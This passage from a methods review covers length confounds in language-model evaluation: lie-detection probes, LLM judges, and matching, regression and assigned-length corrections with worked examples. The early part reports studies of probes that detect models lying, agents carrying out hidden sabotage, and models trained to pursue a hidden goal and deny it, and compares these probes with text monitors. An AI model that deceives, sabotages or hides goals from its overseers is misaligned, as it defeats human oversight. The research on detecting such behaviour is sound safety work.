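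They also collected false answers from models playing characters such as flat-earthers, and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. When each answer kept its own prompt, a probe could separate the true answers from the false ones by recognising the prompt. A stricter test placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Own prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
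|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, contrasting instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-playing | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer falsely, so that obeying meant lying. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove that cue. The improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence that the method helps.

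They did not test length, and their models answered in one short sentence, so length had little room to vary. The same approach would suit length, but the training set would need lies that are longer than the honest answers about as often as they are shorter. The probe reads only the token that marks the end of the answer. This avoids dilution, but that token's activations may still contain information about length.

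In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) present FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the model knowingly says something false in its last reply. They balanced the labels exactly and controlled for conversation length and number of messages.

Probes trained on FIBS detected hidden sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.987 in one test environment and 0.980 in another. The strongest text-based monitors that saw only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes also had far more varied training data than earlier probes, and some had a more powerful design, so these results don't show how much controlling for length contributed.

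### Subtracting two replies in the same context

Hollinsworth and colleagues also changed how they score a conversation. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the conversation twice, once with "Yes." as the model's reply and once with "No." The difference is the contrast score. If c is the conversation, a the reply and g(c) any part of the probe's score that depends only on the conversation, then

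s(c, a) = t(c, a) + g(c)

s(c, Yes) − s(c, No) = t(c, Yes) − t(c, No).

Subtracting one reply's score from the other's removes any length bias that adds the same amount to both. Suppose the replies score 2.0 and 0.5 after a short conversation, and 3.5 and 2.0 after a long one. The difference is 1.5 both times. But if a long conversation halves both scores instead, the difference shrinks to 0.75, so subtraction doesn't remove every effect of length.

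The method also limits dilution, because the probes read only tokens from the added question and reply, however long the preceding conversation is. Length can still cause problems indirectly. In the environment with long episodes, general questions about misbehaviour produced false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

Their best evidence against a length explanation comes from models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. A probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. The probe might have detected other differences between the models, but a further test compared true and false denials from the same model. The AUROC in that test was between 0.904 and 0.997 for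 five of eight models, and 0.63 for the worst.

A simpler way to hold the context constant is to compare a deceptive and a truthful answer to the same prompt. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe scored the deceptive answer higher 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers had instructed the model to deceive, but only 53% to 72% of the time when the deception was spontaneous. Pairing answers this way removes differences between prompts, including their length, but the two answers can still differ in length.

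### What a length-only baseline adds

Althoubi's advice to report a length-only baseline beside every uncertainty score also applies to probes. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports such a baseline for a probe that predicts, from the prompt's activations, whether a model's code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. With the linear effect of prompt length removed from every activation, the probe still reached 0.842.

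Subtracting the baseline from the probe's AUROC would have been misleading. The baseline, which used length alone, scored 0.157 above chance, but removing length's linear effect lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.039, presumably because other information in the activations largely compensated. More flexible models that used only prompt length also scored well below the adjusted probe, although a probe could still use nonlinear information about length in the activations.

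A length correction can also matter for one comparison and not for others. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses a detector that adds up evidence over all the tokens of an answer, so its score grows with length. Regressing out length changed nearly every AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01. The exception was a test comparing text from a model told to love owls with text from a model given no instructions, where the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

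## Matching, regression, normalisation and assigned length compared

Length matching, length regression, length normalisation and assigned length can give very different results on the same data. They rest on different assumptions, and some answer different questions.

### What the comparison should show

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know the total effect of its training, including any effect that comes from making answers longer or shorter. Estimating this total effect requires a scoring method that measures the right thing, but no correction for length. If a judge rewards padding, replacing the judge is better than correcting its scores for length.

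A researcher who wants to know why the training had its effect may ask how much of the effect would remain if answers were the same length with and without the training. Statisticians call this remaining effect the controlled direct effect. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is an attempt to estimate it.

Comparing two existing datasets involves no intervention. The researcher wants to know whether the texts differ in anything besides length, or whether a detector relies on anything besides length. Matching suits this purpose. Devbunova, for example, matched the length distributions of benchmark questions and user prompts.

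### An example in which the sign flips

Suppose an experimenter compares answers from a trained model (T = 1) and an untrained one (T = 0). Each answer also has an amount of substance, U, which nobody measures. It averages zero, varies from answer to answer, and is unaffected by the training. Length in tokens, L, and the score, S, are

L = 300 + 200T + 100U

S = 2T + 0.03L + 3U.

Training adds 200 tokens to an answer, and each unit of substance adds 100 tokens. Training itself raises the score by 2 points, each token raises it by 0.03, and each unit of substance raises it by 3.

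Putting the first equation into the second gives

S = 9 + 8T + 6U.

U has the same average in both groups, so the 8-point difference in average scores is the total effect. Of these 8 points, 6 come from the 200 extra tokens (0.03 × 200) and 2 would remain if length were held fixed.

A regression on T and L ought to return the 2, but it doesn't. Rearranging the length equation gives U = (L − 300 − 200T)/100, so

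S = 2T + 0.03L + 3(L − 300 − 200T)/100 = −9 − 4T + 0.06L.

The regression fits the data perfectly but estimates the effect of training as −4, wrongly suggesting that training made the answers worse. It also estimates the effect of each token at twice its true value. A larger sample would not correct these errors.

Matching on the actual length gives the same result, and three answers are enough to show why.

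| Answer | Substance | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, average substance | 0 | 300 | 9 |
| Trained model, average substance | 0 | 500 | 17 |
| Untrained model, high substance | 2 | 500 | 21 |

Training made all the model's answers longer, so an average one now reaches 500 tokens. The untrained model's answers reach 500 only when they contain two extra units of substance. Matching therefore compares ordinary answers from the trained model with unusually good ones from the untrained model. The extra substance is worth 6 points and training adds only 2, so the trained model appears 4 points worse.

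If the experimenter could set every answer to 500 tokens without changing its substance, the score would be S = 2T + 15 + 3U. The average difference would be 2, the correct effect at a fixed length.

The example is extreme because training and substance determine length exactly. If U has a standard deviation of 1 and length also varies at random with a standard deviation of s tokens, the regression returns

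2 − 60,000/(10,000 + s²).

The estimate is −1 when s is 100 and 0.8 when s is 200. More random variation in length reduces the bias, but the estimate stays below 2.

The bias goes the other way when training shortens answers. Suppose training removes 200 tokens and has a direct effect, meaning the effect at a fixed length, of −2. The total effect is then −8, but the regression gives +4. Han's rejected regression also changed sign from negative to positive, though not necessarily for the same reason.

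The empathy experiment in *Detection != Reliable Control* may have a milder form of the problem. Adjusting for length and prompt removed about two thirds of the drop in GPT-4o's understanding score. If answers with more substance were both longer and better rated, that adjustment was too large. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes differences in substance between prompts, but not between the answers themselves.

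### Post-treatment bias in other fields

Statisticians have warned for decades about comparing groups at the same value of a post-treatment variable. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that such a comparison has no causal interpretation in general, unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) demonstrated the bias with a real experiment. About 1,200 people read a short biography of an American state judge. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Participants then said how likely they would be to vote to keep the judge in office, on a four-point scale, and how liberal or conservative the judge seemed.

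| Analysis | Effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|
| All participants | −0.21 |
| Regression with perceived ideological distance from the judge | −0.06 |
| Only participants who felt close to the judge | +0.26 |
| Only participants who felt further away | −0.46 |

Only the first row is a valid estimate of the endorsement's effect. Reading about the endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who read about it and still felt close to the judge were more conservative than those who felt close without having read about it. Selecting people by perceived distance undid the random assignment, just as selecting answers by length does in the worked example.

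This mistake is common even among experienced researchers. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, 35 controlled for a variable that the treatment could have affected, or dropped cases based on one. Montgomery and colleagues also reject the popular safeguard of testing whether the groups differ significantly in that variable. A non-significant difference in average length would not make matching on length safe, because the training could still have lengthened some answers and shortened others.

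Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, give a general formula for the bias. Let a be the effect of the treatment on length, b the effect of substance on length, and c the effect of substance on the score, with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the treatment has no direct effect at all, a linear regression that includes length returns

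−abc / (1 − a²).

When a, b and c are all positive, a harmless treatment looks harmful. The same reasoning may explain a famous puzzle in medicine. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, they die less often. If a low-weight baby's mother doesn't smoke, its weight must have some other cause, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

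### When regression and matching work

The formula gives zero bias if a, b or c is zero. If length varies only because of the training and random differences in wording, b is zero, and both regression and matching return 2 in the worked example. Both methods also use answers the experimenter already has, which avoids the expense of generating more.

A regression can work even when substance affects length, if the experimenter measures substance and includes it. In the worked example this recovers the 2, provided length also varies for some other reason. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own answers, comes close to this design. It compares the judges' scores with human ratings of the same answers, using the ratings as a measure of quality. The judges' scores rose with length, but adding a length term left the estimates of self-preference virtually unchanged.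 The human ratings make this check more convincing than a regression on length alone.

Dropping answers can also be harmless. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) proves that researchers can sometimes compare only the remaining cases without measuring U. This requires the treatment and U to cause cases to drop out independently of each other.

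For instance, suppose that each model writes 100 substantial answers and 100 thin ones, and that 30% of the substantial answers and 10% of the thin ones hit the generation cap. A software fault also cuts off a random 20% of the trained model's answers. The untrained model finishes 70 substantial answers and 90 thin ones, and the trained model finishes 56 and 72, which is the same ratio. Dropping the unfinished answers is therefore safe if both models started with the same mix. It would not be safe if training had made every answer longer, because more of the substantial answers would reach the cap.

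Agreement between regression and matching is weak evidence that either is right, since both return −4 in the worked example. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* applied both methods to the same patient descriptions, and most of the large effects remained after adjusting for length. Length is therefore an unlikely explanation for those effects, but both methods would be wrong in the same way if longer descriptions also differed in some unmeasured quality.

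Matching discards data, sometimes most of it, while a regression usually assumes that each additional word, or each doubling of length, has the same effect. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found a relationship that doesn't fit this assumption. When a model's answer was wrong, people had an estimated 25% chance of judging it correctly if it was short, 54% if it was medium-length and 31% if it was long. A straight line fitted to these three points would rise by only 3 percentage points per step and miss the peak at medium length.

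### Assigning the length

Assigned length avoids post-treatment bias because the experimenter chooses the target before the model writes anything, so a substantial answer is no more likely than a thin one to end up in the 500-token group. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (2018), Acharya, Blackwell and Sen recommend a similar approach for surveys. They argue that explaining an effect by what respondents inferred "breaks" the experiment, because nobody randomised those inferences, and they describe designs that keep more of the benefits of random assignment.

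*Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020) defines the controlled direct effect as the average change in the outcome when the treatment changes and the mediator stays at a given level. For a trained and an untrained model and a length m, this is

CDE(m) = E[ S(1, m) − S(0, m) ],

where S(1, m) is the score that the trained model's answer would get at length m, and S(0, m) is the score for the untrained model's answer.

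*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that the definition requires a clear way of setting the mediator. This is difficult for text because an experimenter can get a 500-token answer by asking for one, cutting a longer answer or padding a shorter one, and the three results may have quite different content.

Models also don't follow length instructions exactly. When Han asked for 800 characters, the original model wrote a median of 1,062 and the disclosure-trained model 620. Suppose the trained model in the worked example writes 100 tokens more than the untrained one at the same target. Comparing the groups as assigned then gives 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5, which is between the effect at a fixed length and the total effect. This is a valid estimate of the effect of training when both models receive the same instruction.

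Length instructions can also change content. If the untrained model adds one unit of substance when asked for 500 tokens, and the trained model doesn't, the difference becomes 2 − 3 = −1. Checking the content of a sample of answers at each target length would help detect this.

The effect at a fixed length may also depend on which length the experimenter chooses. Suppose each token adds 0.04 points to the trained model's score but only 0.03 to the untrained model's. Training then adds 5 points at 300 tokens and 7 points at 500. The total effect is 13 points, so subtraction would attribute 8 points to length if the experimenter chose 300 tokens and 6 if they chose 500. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that this subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation when the treatment and the mediator interact, as they do here. Testing several lengths, as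 Han did, is therefore much more informative than testing one.

Researchers can also combine assigned length with regression. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested models under several verbosity conditions and estimated how average score changed with average length. It then adjusted each answer's score to a reference length (1,151 characters for one type of clinical case). An answer with a safety-critical error kept its score of zero, so a dangerous answer could not gain points for being short.

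In the worked example, if the instructions changed only length, varying them would recover the true effect of 0.03 points per token. Subtracting 0.03 × 200 = 6 points from the total effect of 8 leaves the correct 2 points. The ordinary regression estimates 0.06 points per token, so it subtracts 12 points and leaves −4. The combined method therefore corrects the per-token estimate, but it would subtract too much if more detailed answers also contained more substance.

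### Dividing, cutting and padding

Dividing a score by length assumes that the two are proportional. In the worked example, the average trained answer scores 17 points in 500 tokens, or 3.4 points per 100 tokens, compared with 3.0 for the average untrained answer. Adding 5 points to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged but reverses this ranking, with the trained model at 4.4 points per 100 tokens and the untrained model at 4.7.

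Dividing by length works for counts that grow in proportion to it, such as counts of rare leaks. Wang and colleagues found, when selecting training data, that even an average per token can depend on how a text is divided into steps. For memorised text, Cooper and colleagues needed a separate threshold for each length.

Cutting every text to the same length removes content. If an experimenter cuts the average answers in the example to 300 tokens, the trained one scores 11 and the untrained one 9, which gives the correct difference of 2. But this works only if the first 300 tokens contain whatever earned the trained answer its extra 2 points. If a caveat in the last sentence earned them, the cut removes it and the difference falls to zero.

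Padding keeps the original content but adds text that no model would normally write. Adding 200 empty tokens to the average untrained answer raises its score from 9 to 15 if the judge treats padding like any other text, which leaves the correct difference of 2. The difference stays at 8 if the judge ignores the padding, and grows to 10 if the judge deducts 0.01 points per padding token. An activation probe can also react to the padding itself, which is a concern with Nyoma's repeated "Note:".

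### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | Main failure | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | The scoring method measures the right thing | Includes any bias of the judge towards length | The total effect of an intervention |
| Length matching | Texts of equal length are otherwise comparable | Compares unlike answers if the intervention changed their length; discards data | Existing datasets; a quick check |
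| Length regression | As for matching, and the length effect has the assumed shape | Can shrink, inflate or reverse an effect | A quick check, especially with a separate measure of quality |
| Length normalisation | The total is proportional to length | Creates a new dependence on length | Rare events and simple counts |
| Cutting to a common length | The part that remains contains what matters | Removes late warnings, hedges and conclusions | Openings; how something builds up over a text |
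| Padding | Added text acts like ordinary text of the same length | The judge or probe reacts to the padding | Testing how a judge or probe responds to length |
| Assigned length | Models roughly follow the instruction, and it doesn't change content differently in each group | Missed targets; changed content | The effect of an intervention at a fixed length |
| Assigned length with regression | The instructions change only length, and the length effect has the assumed shape | Overcorrects if longer versions contain more substance | Comparing many models at a reference length |

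For a new experiment on a trained model, it is usually best to report the total effect and add a test with several assigned lengths. If the researcher can't generate new answers, a regression or matched comparison on the existing ones is still worth running. If adjusting for length this way changes the estimated effect a lot, that is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that length caused the original result.

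### What to report

Readers can judge most length problems for themselves if a study reports four things:

- **The distribution of lengths in each group.** An average can hide a few very long answers or a lack of overlap between the groups. The study should also name the unit, and the tokenizer if the unit is tokens.
- **The share of answers that reached the generation cap, for each group.** In Han's main measurement, 55% to 75% of answers reached the cap for most models, but fewer than 1.3% did for the style-trained ones.
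- **A length-only baseline.** For a detector, this is the AUROC of length alone. For a judge, it can be the change in score when length doubles. Ansari and colleagues report that doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places on one set of medical questions, and by 1.66 to 3.00 places in simulated consultations. These figures include any real advantage of longer answers, and they show that a correction estimated on one task may not suit another.
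- **The results before and after the correction, with intervals and the number of answers that remained.** In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, matching on length halved an LLM judge's slight preference for the clarity of descriptions written without the outline, from 0.26 to 0.13 standard deviations. The study describes this effect as unchanged, but because it gives both figures, readers can see that it shrank.
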